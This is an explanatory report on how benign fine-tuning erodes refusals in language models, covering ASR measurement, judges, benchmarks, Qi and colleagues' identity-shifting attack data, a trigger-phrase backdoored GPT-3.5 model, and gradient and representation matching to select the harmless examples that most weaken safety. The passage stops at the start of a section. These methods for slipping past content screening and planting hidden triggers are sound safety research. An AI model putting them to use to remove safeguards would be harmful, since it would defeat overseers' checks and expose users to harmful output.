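# How the choice of benign fine-tuning dataset affects tests of safety erosion

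## What safety erosion is and how it is measured

Safety erosion is the rise in harmful answers that follows when someone fine-tunes a language model that had learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model means training it further, usually on a small dataset, to suit a particular job such as tutoring or customer support. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models partly so that others can fine-tune them, and in 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples they uploaded. Training on harmful material predictably makes a model less safe, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that harmless material can do so too. Later work has found that the size of the effect depends heavily on which harmless material is used.

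### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training on an enormous body of text makes these probabilities more accurate. The resulting model has learned a great deal, some of it dangerous, and has no particular tendency to withhold any of it.

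Models learn to refuse in a later stage of training, called alignment. Developers train the model on demonstrations of good answers (instruction tuning) and then on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimisation). When a request is harmful, the good answer is a refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale by training two open models on roughly 10,000 harmful requests, each paired with an explicit refusal written by GPT-4o. Afterwards, neither model gave an unsafe answer to any request in their test. In this report, an aligned model is one that has had such training and no further fine-tuning.

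### What fine-tuning optimises

In supervised fine-tuning each example has a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user message *u* and a target answer *a*. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to make the target answers more probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta)$$

over the *m* examples. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the logarithm turns into a sum over answer tokens. Take an answer of two tokens to which the model gives probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. Its loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92, and it falls towards zero as both probabilities approach 1. The system prompt and the user's message only set the context; the model gets no training in producing them.

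A benign dataset contains no harmful requests, so the training loss does not increase if the model stops refusing them. But the model uses the same weights to answer benign questions and to refuse harmful requests. Every update changes those weights, so training on benign data can also weaken refusals.

There are several explanations for why harmless data can erode safety. Qi and colleagues suggested catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones, or a tension between being helpful and being harmless, since training on data in which every request gets an answer pulls the model towards answering. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) points to the first few words of the answer. A model that has just learned to begin with "1." may no longer begin with "I'm sorry". Whatever the cause, the model does not seem to lose the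 ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In a model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data, the signal for refusal still rose from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and went higher. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero, which would be surprising if the model had lost that ability. Their evidence comes from two model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

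### One test, step by step

The usual experiment has hardly changed since 2023. In one example, Guo and colleagues gave an aligned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmful requests from a test set called HEx-PHI. A second model, GPT-4o mini, classified 6.2% of the answers as unsafe. The researchers then trained all the aligned model's weights on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. They made five passes over the examples in batches of 20, for a total of 25 updates. When they repeated the test, the unsafe share was 75.4%, averaged over two training runs.

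That share is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful test requests that the model answers}}{\text{all harmful test requests}}$$

The name comes from research on deliberate attacks but is also used when there is no attack. The safety erosion in this run is the difference, 69.2 percentage points. Because the run used no defence, this figure is also the baseline for judging any defence with this model, dataset and training recipe.

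Such a comparison needs two precautions. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after training, because a system prompt alone can change how often a model refuses. One should also check that the fine-tuned model still works, because an incoherent model cannot give competent harmful help, and its ASR may fall for that reason alone. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca for one, three and five passes, the share of answers with the worst rating fell from 31.8% to 27.3% to 23.0%, and they suspected overfitting rather than any return of safety. In the Llama run above, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the model was damaged but could clearly still answer questions.

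### Who decides that an answer is harmful

The method that takes the least computation is to search each answer for about four dozen phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". Researchers count an answer as a success for the attacker if it contains none of them, and the share of such answers is the keyword attack success rate (ASR). Alternatively, researchers give a judge model the request, the answer and a set of rules, and ask it for a rating. On the scale that Qi and colleagues introduced, 1 means that the model refused or changed the subject; 2, that it gave a warning or neutral, general information; 3, that it engaged with the request but produced nothing clearly inappropriate; 4, that it produced prohibited content but fell short of what the user wanted; and 5, that it fully complied. The harmfulness score is the average rating, and the judge ASR is usually the share of answers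 rated 5.

The five answers below show how the measures can give different results. Qi and colleagues describe the second and third; the other three are invented.

| Answer to a harmful request | Refusal phrase? | Keyword verdict | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain refusal | Yes | Refused | 1 |
| Asked to lure gamblers with a "sure" system, the model writes a post on responsible gambling | No | Answered | 1 |
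| Instructions for a network attack, closing with a remark that such attacks are illegal | Yes | Refused | 5 |
| A loosely relevant reply without warnings | No | Answered | 3 |
| Complete instructions, no disclaimer | No | Answered | 5 |

The keyword ASR is 60%, the judge ASR 40% and the harmfulness score 3.0. The keyword and judge verdicts conflict outright on the second and third answers. These two errors offset each other, so a keyword ASR can be close to a judge ASR even when many of the individual keyword verdicts are wrong.

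Keyword matching tends to give a higher figure than a model judge. For GPT-3.5 Turbo after one pass over Alpaca, Qi and colleagues obtained 44.55% by keywords and 31.8% from their GPT-4 judge. The figures before fine-tuning were 11.21% and 5.5%, so the measured erosion was 33 points by keywords and 26 by the judge. In a Llama model trained on 100 openly harmful examples, He and colleagues found a wider gap, with 95.3% by keywords and 65.8% from a GPT-3.5 judge. Their judge gave lower ratings to vague or repetitive answers, which a list of phrases cannot detect.

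Judges deserve more trust than keywords, but their ratings are not fully reliable. Four of the study's authors rated 400 answers using the rules that Qi and colleagues had given to GPT-4. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.54 on the full scale, and 0.79 when they reduced the ratings to harmful or not. So the binary verdict is fairly reliable, but the distinction between a 3 and a 4 is not. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) collected over 7,000 human judgments and classified answers by their substance. An answer with a disclaimer still counts as compliance if it helps, and one that opens with "Sure" still counts as a refusal if nothing useful follows.

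Papers that report ASR do not all use the same judge. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, uses the majority vote of three specialised classifiers. A reported ASR is therefore incomplete unless the judge is also named.

### The harmful requests

The choice of test requests matters about as much as the choice of judge. Five collections recur in this literature.

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, has 520 harmful instructions, all of them direct commands.
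- HEx-PHI is the set that Qi and colleagues built from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI: 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 prohibited uses, among them malware, fraud and privacy violation.
- HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues (2024), is a further collection of harmful requests, and one of the earlier benchmarks whose categories Xie and colleagues merged into their own.
- SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, ten for each of 44 narrow topics.
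- DirectHarm4, from Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, has 400 direct requests in four categories.

SORRY-Bench spreads its requests evenly across topics because Xie and colleagues found that earlier collections were unbalanced. Fraud, for instance, appeared about three times as often as self-harm. An ASR is an average over requests, so topics with more requests affect it more. This matters because Qi and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning eroded safety more on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other topics, in both models they tested.

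Lyu and colleagues built DirectHarm4 around that unevenness. Some of their fine-tuned models did well on AdvBench yet answered many harmful requests of certain types, so the team collected requests from the types the models answered most often. One Llama 2 model that they fine-tuned on school maths scored 0.26% on AdvBench and 11% on DirectHarm4, with the same judge and prompt format. DirectHarm4 is more sensitive by design, so its scores overstate how often a model would answer requests from a broad mix of harmful types.

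### The fine-tuning data, and what "benign" means

The examples below illustrate the datasets that researchers use for training. The Alpaca and Dolly examples come from He and colleagues, and the identity-shifting example comes from Qi and colleagues. The maths and code examples are made up in the style of the datasets they represent.

| Dataset | What it contains | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Short general instructions with answers | "Name an animal that can fly", answered in one sentence about birds, bats and insects |
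| Dolly | General instructions, some with a passage to work from | A passage on brewing tea, a request for the steps, and two numbered steps in reply |
| GSM8K | About 8,500 school maths problems in words | A baker sells 12 loaves, then half as many again; the answer works out 12 + 6 = 18 |
| Identity-shifting data | Ten handwritten conversations that give the model a fully obedient persona | A request to explain gravity, answered correctly after a set declaration of obedience |
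| Insecure code | Programming requests answered with flawed code | A database lookup that works but inserts the visitor's text without checking it |

In this field, a dataset is benign if it contains no harmful requests and no harmful answers. Reading the examples is enough to check this, but learning how the dataset affects a model requires training the model on it and testing the result. For example, Qi and colleagues wrote the ten identity-shifting conversations to break a model's refusals, yet neither OpenAI's moderation service nor their own GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. Insecure code is a borderline case because the requests are ordinary but a security reviewer would object to the answers.

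Ensuring that a dataset's content is benign takes some work. He and colleagues filtered Alpaca and Dolly before use, removing entries with malicious prompts and entries in which the answer was a refusal. The second step is easy to overlook, but a few leftover refusals can act as a small amount of safety training and could make a dataset appear to erode safety less than the rest of its contents would.

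### Comparing examples inside the model

If reading an example does not reveal its effect, researchers can examine how it changes the model. Much of the later research uses three concepts that are simple in two dimensions.

The gradient of an example is a list with one number for each weight, giving how fast the loss on that example changes as the weight increases. A training step moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has only two weights, and a harmful example (a harmful request with a compliant answer) has the gradient *h* = (3, 4). A harmless example has the gradient *b* = (4, 3). To compare them, multiply the matching entries, add up, and divide by the two lengths:

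$$\cos(h,b) = \frac{3\cdot 4 + 4\cdot 3}{5 \cdot 5} = \frac{24}{25} = 0.96$$

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A small step of size η on the harmless example lowers the loss on the harmful one by roughly η times the numerator. With η = 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.24, and the model becomes more likely to give the harmful answer without having been trained on it. A different harmless example, with gradient *c* = (0, −5), has a cosine of −0.8 with *h*, and a step on it would raise the harmful example's loss by about 0.2. Real models have billions of weights, which makes the cosines smaller. The average similarities that He and colleagues report between benign and harmful gradients all lie within 0.1 of zero.

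A hidden state is also a list of numbers, but it describes the text rather than the update. Each layer of the model computes one at each token, and He and colleagues use the last layer's state at the final token of the answer. If one example had the state (1, 2) and another had (2, 4), their cosine would be 1, because cosine ignores magnitude. If two texts have similar hidden states, the model represents them similarly, but training on them would not necessarily change the weights in similar ways.

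None of this shows which dataset should represent ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who wants to know whether a model will stay safe after customers fine-tune it cannot try every dataset they might upload, and must choose one or two to represent the rest. Qi and colleagues chose Alpaca and Dolly. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tunes on GSM8K to test a defence under what it calls "ordinary downstream adaptation", and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also uses GSM8K as its only benign dataset, with DirectHarm4 as the test. Each choice is defensible, but each determines in advance how much erosion there is to find.

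## General instruction data and identity-shifting data

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues published the first comparison of how different fine-tuning datasets affect the same aligned models. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (the June 2023 version) and Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's open chat model with 7 billion parameters. Newer models replaced both long ago, but later researchers kept the datasets, the test requests and often the training settings, so many current figures can only be understood by comparing them with the original results.

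### The 2023 comparison

The team arranged its fine-tuning data by how openly harmful it was. The most harmful data paired harmful requests with harmful answers, taken from adversarial conversations that Anthropic had released. The ten identity-shifting conversations, which the team called "implicitly harmful", were in the middle. The benign data came from Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct. LLaVA-Instruct is a set of about 80,000 instructions about images, which the team used to connect Llama 2 to an image encoder. To remove leftover safety examples, the researchers searched Alpaca and Dolly for sensitive phrases. They deleted 1,902 examples from Alpaca, leaving about 50,000, and 387 from Dolly, leaving about 14,600.

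They then gave every model the 330 requests of HEx-PHI, with the same system prompt used in its training. The image model also received a picture of random noise with each request. The models always produced their most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness from the answers. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the judge ASR, here the share of answers rated 5, before and after fine-tuning.

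| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Passes | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | about 50,000 | 1 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | about 14,600 | 1 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | about 80,000 | 1 | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 | 3 | 0% → 7.3% | 0% → 54.2% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 | 5 | 0% → 49.1% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
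| Openly harmful | 10 | 5 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Openly harmful | 100 | 5 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

The starting rates differ within a column because each kind of data came with its own system prompt. Llama 2 fully complied with 1 of 330 harmful requests before training on Alpaca and with 53 afterwards. Alpaca eroded safety more than Dolly in both models, but the gap in Llama 2 was only 13 requests, and another training run might well have changed it.

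The figures people usually quote for identity-shifting data are peaks, reached after ten passes for GPT-3.5 Turbo (87.3%) and five for Llama 2 (72.1%). The openly harmful examples had five passes in both models. After five passes, the ten harmless conversations did more damage than ten harmful examples in Llama 2 (72.1% against 50.0%) but much less in GPT-3.5 Turbo (49.1% against 88.8%). The claim that harmless data can erode safety more than the same amount of harmful data therefore holds for Llama 2 but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

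The training settings also differed. For Alpaca, the researchers followed Meta's recommended recipe for Llama 2, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128 examples, or about 390 updates in one pass. For the identity data, they used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and put all ten examples in one batch, so five passes made five updates. When they trained on Alpaca at the higher learning rate, the judge ASR rose from 16.1% to 34.2%, and with batches of 16 it reached 46.4%. The settings can therefore explain part of the gap, but even the highest Alpaca result was well below the identity data's 72.1%.

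A general loss of ability does not explain the difference in judge ASR either. On MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation scored out of 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.00 to 6.68 after fine-tuning on Alpaca and to 6.62 after ten passes over the identity data. The drops were nearly the same, yet the judge ASR was 31.8% after Alpaca and 87.3% after the identity data.

The measured difference between the identity data and Alpaca depends on the scoring method. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ASR after training on the identity data was nearly three times the ASR after training on Alpaca when GPT-4 judged the responses, but less than twice when keywords were used. Keywords gave a higher ASR than the GPT-4 judge for the Alpaca-trained model and a slightly lower one for the model trained on identity data (83.94% against 87.3%).

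Which dataset does more damage also depends on the fine-tuning method. Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama 2 experiments with methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of added ones. With LoRA, identity data still produced the higher judge ASR, at 67.3% compared with 25.2% for Alpaca. With LLaMA-Adapter, the order reversed, with 13.9% for identity data and 26.4% for Alpaca. With prefix tuning, which trains a few vectors that the model processes ahead of the text, identity data left the ASR at 0% and raised the harmfulness score only from 1.02 to 1.32, while Alpaca still produced an ASR of 24.8%. This happened even though the team had searched for the most damaging settings for the identity data and used only recommended settings for Alpaca. It is unclear why the ten identity conversations had so little effect with prefix tuning, since 100 openly harmful examples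 raised the ASR to 42.4% by the same method. Alpaca's effect was smaller than that of the identity data in most runs, but it varied much less.

### Why ten examples can do so much

In half of the ten conversations, the model describes its new identity as an agent that puts obedience above its own judgment. In the other half, it carries out ordinary tasks, such as explaining gravity, and starts every answer with the same statement of agreement. Qi and colleagues based the design on role-play and on making a model start its answer by agreeing, two known ways to get around refusals through prompts alone.

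The opening of a response matters because a language model writes from left to right. A refusal normally comes in the first few words, and once an answer has begun with agreement, the most probable continuation is to comply. Suppose an aligned model opens with agreement on 1% of harmful requests and gives real help in 80% of those cases. It then answers 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8% of harmful requests by that route. If training raises the first number to 90% and leaves the second unchanged, the result is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a handful of updates could have such a large effect by changing only how the model begins its answers, without teaching it anything about harmful topics.

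Alpaca and the identity data both train a model to answer every request, but the identity data trains it to begin every answer the same way, while Alpaca's answers begin in thousands of different ways.

Qi and colleagues then tested the models under conditions similar to training, keeping the persona in the system prompt and wording each harmful request in the same format as the harmless training tasks. Before fine-tuning, both models had a judge ASR of 0% with the same prompt, so the persona alone did not make them comply. The fine-tuned models might still have refused the requests without the persona.

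*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes audits in which an AI agent examines a fine-tuned model and its training data for signs of tampering. In one audit, the agent found identity-shifting examples in the data and tested the model with that persona. With the persona prompt, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 51.00% of cases, compared with 5.33% for the original model. With a standard system prompt, the fine-tuned model's rate was only 2.33%. These are an AI agent's own measurements of one model, so they need confirmation. If they are right, nearly all of the erosion appears only with the persona prompt, and an evaluator who had not seen the training data could easily have passed the model as safe.

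In a separate experiment with openly harmful data, Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose behaviour depended on a trigger phrase. It gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase and to 63.3% of the same requests when the phrase followed them.

The effect of the identity data is also easy to undo, at least relative to the dataset's size. Adding ten refusal examples to the ten conversations lowered the judge ASR of GPT-3.5 Turbo after ten passes from 87.3% to 13.0%. Adding 1,000 refusals to Alpaca lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%, and adding 500 did slightly better, at 19.7%. The two mixtures are not equivalent, because refusals made up half of the identity mixture and about 2% of the Alpaca one. Still, someone who tested this remedy only on the identity data would overestimate how well it works.

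### Is identity-shifting data a fair benign case?

This report's definition counts the ten conversations as benign, for a practical reason. A company that sells fine-tuning and screens uploads for harmful content has to deal with whatever passes the screening, and it cannot see the intentions of the person who wrote the data. Legitimate customers also give their models new names and tell them to follow instructions closely, so data in this form is not unusual.

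Qi and colleagues wrote the identity-shifting examples as an attack and kept them apart from their benign datasets. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, also treat these conversations as an attack and use Alpaca and Dolly as benign data. A careful human reader would probably agree with this classification. Although no individual sentence is toxic, the conversations state that the model will not judge what it is told to do. That is a direct instruction to give up refusing, whereas Alpaca merely lacks refusals. A customer who wants a model for tutoring or for summarising reports has no reason to write such conversations.

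Whether the identity data is a good test depends on what the experiment is for. It is a good test of whether screening by content can protect a fine-tuning service, and in 2023 such screening plainly could not. It is a poor guide to how much safety an ordinary customer loses by accident, because Qi and colleagues chose both the training data and the test prompt to make the loss large. An average over "benign" datasets that includes it would mix the two questions, so it is better to report its result separately. Qi and colleagues also foresaw that an attacker could search ordinary data for the examples that most erode safety, which would blur the distinction between deliberate attacks and accidental safety loss.

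### Which kinds of harm increase most

An overall rate also doesn't show which refusals disappear. The four weak categories in the 2023 experiments (malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning) were noticeably weak in all five benign runs: Alpaca and Dolly on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct on Llama 2. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it could still come from the choice of test requests. Every run used the same 30 requests for each category, and the fraud requests, for example, may just have been easier to answer than those for physical harm.

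Qi and colleagues suggested that developers may have included fewer examples of these topics in safety training, leaving those refusals weaker from the start, or that the imbalance may come from the pretraining data. Their comparison of company policies slightly supports the first explanation. OpenAI's policy prohibits uses involving economic harm and political campaigning, but the researchers found no matching entries in Meta's policy for Llama 2, so Meta may have had less reason to train refusals for them. This cannot fully explain the weakness, because GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it too, even though OpenAI's policy listed both categories.

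Another possible explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that erosion depends on how closely harmful requests resemble the fine-tuning data. Campaign messages, sales copy and computer code look much like the ordinary writing tasks in an instruction dataset. A model fine-tuned on thousands of such tasks may comply more readily with harmful versions of them than with harmful requests unlike anything in the data. If so, a different kind of dataset would weaken different categories. The team instead proposed strengthening the weak categories before release, in the hope that this would make benign fine-tuning safer overall.

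### The same datasets in later studies

In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested how much of the safety erosion came from training choices. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly, Alpaca and the ten identity conversations, first with default settings and then with the best settings they found by varying the learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters. They evaluated the models on AdvBench, using keyword matching to calculate ASR and GPT-4o to score harmfulness.

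| Fine-tuning data | Keyword ASR, default | Harmfulness score, default | Keyword ASR, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96% | 1.59 | 4.62% |
| Alpaca | 18.46% | 1.63 | 8.08% |
| Identity-shifting | 45.77% | 3.21 | 0.0% |

Under default settings, the datasets rank in the same order as in 2023, but the gaps between them differ. Qi and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7b-Chat on AdvBench with keyword scoring, and found attack success rates of 5.2% after training on Alpaca and 93.9% after ten passes over the identity data. The identity data was thus 18 times as damaging as Alpaca in 2023 but two and a half times as damaging in 2025, with the same model, training examples and harmful requests. The training settings probably account for much of this difference. Kim and colleagues used much smaller batches than the 2023 team had used for Alpaca, and a lower learning rate than it had used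 for the identity data. The earlier Alpaca runs suggest that smaller batches increase erosion and a lower learning rate reduces it.

Kim and colleagues conclude from the improvement in the last column that poor training choices cause many of the safety problems that others had blamed on fine-tuning itself. For Dolly the evidence is good, because the better settings also raised the MT-Bench score, from 4.46 to 4.89. For Alpaca that score fell slightly, from 4.98 to 4.67. The zero for the identity data is less reassuring, because the model scored only 3.03 on MT-Bench under either group of settings and was evidently a poor assistant. The last column also shows the best result of a search, and someone fine-tuning a model without testing its safety would have no way to find that result.

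The study also tested a third instruction dataset, ORCA, which covers 15 types of task and has detailed explanations in its answers. Kim and colleagues drew samples of about 15,000 and 50,000 examples, to match Dolly and Alpaca in size. After fine-tuning, the ASR was 0.0% with the smaller sample and 0.19% with the larger, and the models did better on MT-Bench than those trained on Dolly or Alpaca. So a general instruction dataset of the same size can leave refusals almost unchanged, at least in this model and on AdvBench, and if ORCA had been the standard choice in 2023, researchers might have concluded that benign fine-tuning was harmless.

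It is unclear why fine-tuning on ORCA erodes safety so little. The researchers used centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1, to compare each dataset with a collection of safety examples. ORCA scored highest, but only 0.013, against 0.005 for Alpaca and 0.002 for Dolly, and they considered this too low to explain the result alone. A simpler possibility is that ORCA's answers still included some refusals, which acted as safety training. Filtering ORCA the way Qi and colleagues filtered Alpaca and Dolly would test this.

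Older datasets can still erode the safety of newer models. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on Dolly with default settings, the ASR on AdvBench was 63.46% for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, and 49.04% for Microsoft's Phi-3, compared with 15.96% for Llama 2. It is unclear how these figures were scored, because the study attributes them to a judge model, but the Llama 2 figure is identical to the keyword result in its main comparison. The study also gives no rates from before fine-tuning alongside these figures, so the exact erosion cannot be calculated. Most of Qwen's ASR must still come from the fine-tuning, because the same model and data gave 13.27% with better settings.

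The 75.4% that Guo and colleagues (2026) measured in Llama 3.1 after training on 100 Alpaca examples is far above the 16.1% measured in Llama 2 after training on all of Alpaca, although the judge and training recipe were different. *DataShield* (2026), which covers Alpaca and Dolly on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, reports that fine-tuning on even randomly chosen examples left the models' guardrails "highly prone to failure".

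## Finding the most damaging harmless examples by gradient and representation

Fine-tuning on a random sample of Alpaca or Dolly shows the average effect of the examples on a model, but individual examples may differ widely. He et al. (2024) tried to find the examples that do most of the damage. They scored every example in both datasets for its resemblance to openly harmful data, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on only the 100 with the highest scores. If the resemblance matters, these 100 should erode safety more than 100 drawn at random.

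Gradient matching measures the resemblance between two examples by comparing the changes they make to the model's weights, while representation matching compares the hidden states they produce. Neither method compares wording or topic, and only gradient matching is supported by a derivation.

### From one training step to a score

Suppose a model with weights θ takes one training step on a harmless example *z*, with loss ℓ and learning rate η:

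$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(z;\theta)$$

Now take a harmful example *z′* that is not in the training data. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion estimates the new loss on *z′* from the old loss and its gradient:

$$\ell(z';\theta') \approx \ell(z';\theta) + \nabla \ell(z';\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla \ell(z;\theta), \nabla \ell(z';\theta)\rangle$$

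The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the numerator of the cosine similarity. One step on the harmless example therefore lowers the harmful example's loss by about the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients.

The expansion treats the loss as a straight line, which is accurate only close to the starting point. For example, if a model has a single weight *w* = 3 and a harmful loss of *w*², the loss is 9 and its gradient is 6. If the harmless example has a gradient of 2, the formula predicts that a step with η = 0.01 reduces the harmful loss by 0.12, and the true reduction is 0.1196. With η = 0.5, it predicts a reduction of 6, but the true reduction is 5. Real training takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way.

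He and colleagues simplified a method from *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) and computed gradients only at the start of training. *LESS* adds up an example's influence over several stages of training and adjusts for Adam, the optimiser normally used for language models. Given a few examples of a skill such as reasoning, it picks the 5% of a large instruction collection that should teach the skill best. Models trained on that 5% often did better than models trained on the whole collection. In effect, He and colleagues treated answering harmful requests as the skill.

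### Adapting the score to written answers

Raw inner products favour short answers. Xia and colleagues attribute this to averaging. The gradient of an answer is the average of its tokens' gradients, which point in different directions and partly cancel. If an answer had *n* tokens with unrelated gradients of length 1, the average would have a length of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.5 for four tokens and 0.1 for a hundred. At the same angle to a harmful gradient, the four-token answer would score five times as high as the hundred-token one. Rescaling every gradient to length 1 corrects this, because the inner product becomes a cosine and depends only on direction. However, a longer gradient moves the weights further, so the rescaled score no longer estimates how far the harmful loss will fall.

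He et al. also computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a refusal normally appears. In a side experiment, apparently with one run per setting, fine-tuning on the top 100 examples gave an attack success rate of 54.8% with ten tokens and 44.8% with five.

The most important change was to add safe anchors. The harmful anchors were ten requests about illegal activities with compliant answers, drawn from the 100 harmful examples of Qi and colleagues. The safe anchors paired the same ten requests with safe answers, partly uniform refusals and partly more varied explanations of why the model would not help. Averaging the gradients in each set gives two reference gradients, and the score of a harmless example with gradient *g*(*z*) is

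$$\mathrm{score}(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\mathrm{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle = \langle g(z),\; g_{\mathrm{harm}} - g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle$$

The right-hand form shows more clearly what the safe anchors do. Both anchor sets contain the same requests, so whatever their gradients have in common cancels, leaving the difference between complying and refusing. There is also reason to expect this difference to predict ASR better than the harmful loss alone, because whether a model complies depends on how probable the compliant answer is relative to the refusal. The loss is a negative log probability, so by the same Taylor expansion, one step changes the log of the ratio of these two probabilities by about η times the two-sided score, ignoring the rescaling.

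A toy case with two weights shows how much the ranking can change. The harmful anchors have an average gradient of (0.8, 0.6), and the safe anchors have one of (0.8, −0.6). The shared first number represents what a compliant answer and a refusal have in common, such as fluent English about the same subject. Three harmless examples, each with a gradient of length 1, score as follows.

| Example | Gradient | Similarity to harmful anchors | Similarity to safe anchors | Two-sided score |
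|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| Q | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.35 | −0.80 | 1.15 |
| R | (−0.80, 0.60) | −0.28 | −1.00 | 0.72 |

Similarity to the harmful anchors alone ranks the examples P, Q, R, while the two-sided score ranks them Q, R, P. A step on P makes the harmful answer more probable, but it increases the probability of refusal even more. A step on R makes the harmful answer slightly less probable and refusal much less probable, so compliance becomes more likely relative to refusal. Removing the examples closest to harmful data would therefore remove P and keep R.

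### Matching by hidden state

In representation matching, He and colleagues took each harmful anchor and picked the harmless examples whose final-token hidden states had the highest cosine similarity to the anchor's. They used no safe anchors for this method. It runs each example through the model only once and computes no gradients, so it takes much less compute than gradient matching.

The team hypothesized that an example with a hidden state near that of a harmful example would also change the weights in a similar way, but this isn't guaranteed. For one token and one layer, the gradient is the product of the layer's input and an error signal, which describes how the layer's output should change. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore the similarity of the inputs multiplied by the similarity of the errors. Hidden states carry information about the inputs but very little about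 the errors. If the inputs have a similarity of 0.9 and the errors −0.5, the result is −0.45, and the two examples change the weights in partly opposite directions even though the model represents them almost identically.

### What 100 selected examples did

Each fine-tuning run trained all the weights on 100 examples for five epochs, with a batch size of 20. The team then gave the model the 520 requests in AdvBench, and a GPT-3.5 judge rated the answers. The table shows the judge ASR, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

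| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| 100 by representation matching | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| 100 by gradient matching, two-sided | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| The whole dataset, one pass | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

The rate was 0% before fine-tuning and 65.8% (3.0) after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples. The model fully complied with about 68 of the 520 requests after training on random Alpaca examples and about 369 after training on Alpaca examples selected by representation matching, a difference too large to be explained by noise.

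The comparison with openly harmful data attracted the most attention, but it needs careful interpretation. On the judge's scores, the representation-matched examples from Alpaca exceeded the harmful ones by 5 points. That is more than expected from variation between runs, but by keywords the two rates were practically the same, at 94.6% and 95.3%. The models probably refused about equally often, and the judge rated one model's answers as slightly more complete. Gradient-matched examples from Alpaca scored level with the harmful data, and both Dolly selections scored lower. It is safer to conclude that some harmless sets do about as much damage as an openly harmful set of the same size.

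The random baseline is unstable. Its standard deviation on Alpaca is two thirds of its mean, partly because each of the five runs used a different random sample of 100 examples. A researcher who drew only one sample could have found almost no erosion, or twice the average. The selected sets kept the same examples in every run and only the training seed changed, but the gradient selection from Dolly still had a standard deviation of 17 points. Its mean of 53.3% has a standard error of about 8 points, so it is not clearly different from the 44.8% for all of Dolly.

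On Alpaca, by contrast, 100 selected examples did roughly twice the damage of the whole dataset. The training recipes differed (five passes in small batches for the selected examples, one pass in batches of 128 for the full dataset), so selection may not explain the whole gap. Still, the damaging examples must be rare enough that random samples usually contain few of them. Many were lists or arithmetic problems.

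### Where closeness ranks the examples wrongly

He and colleagues also fine-tuned on the 100 lowest-scoring examples, those furthest from the harmful anchors, to test whether closeness to harmful data is all that matters. If it is, these examples should be the safest.

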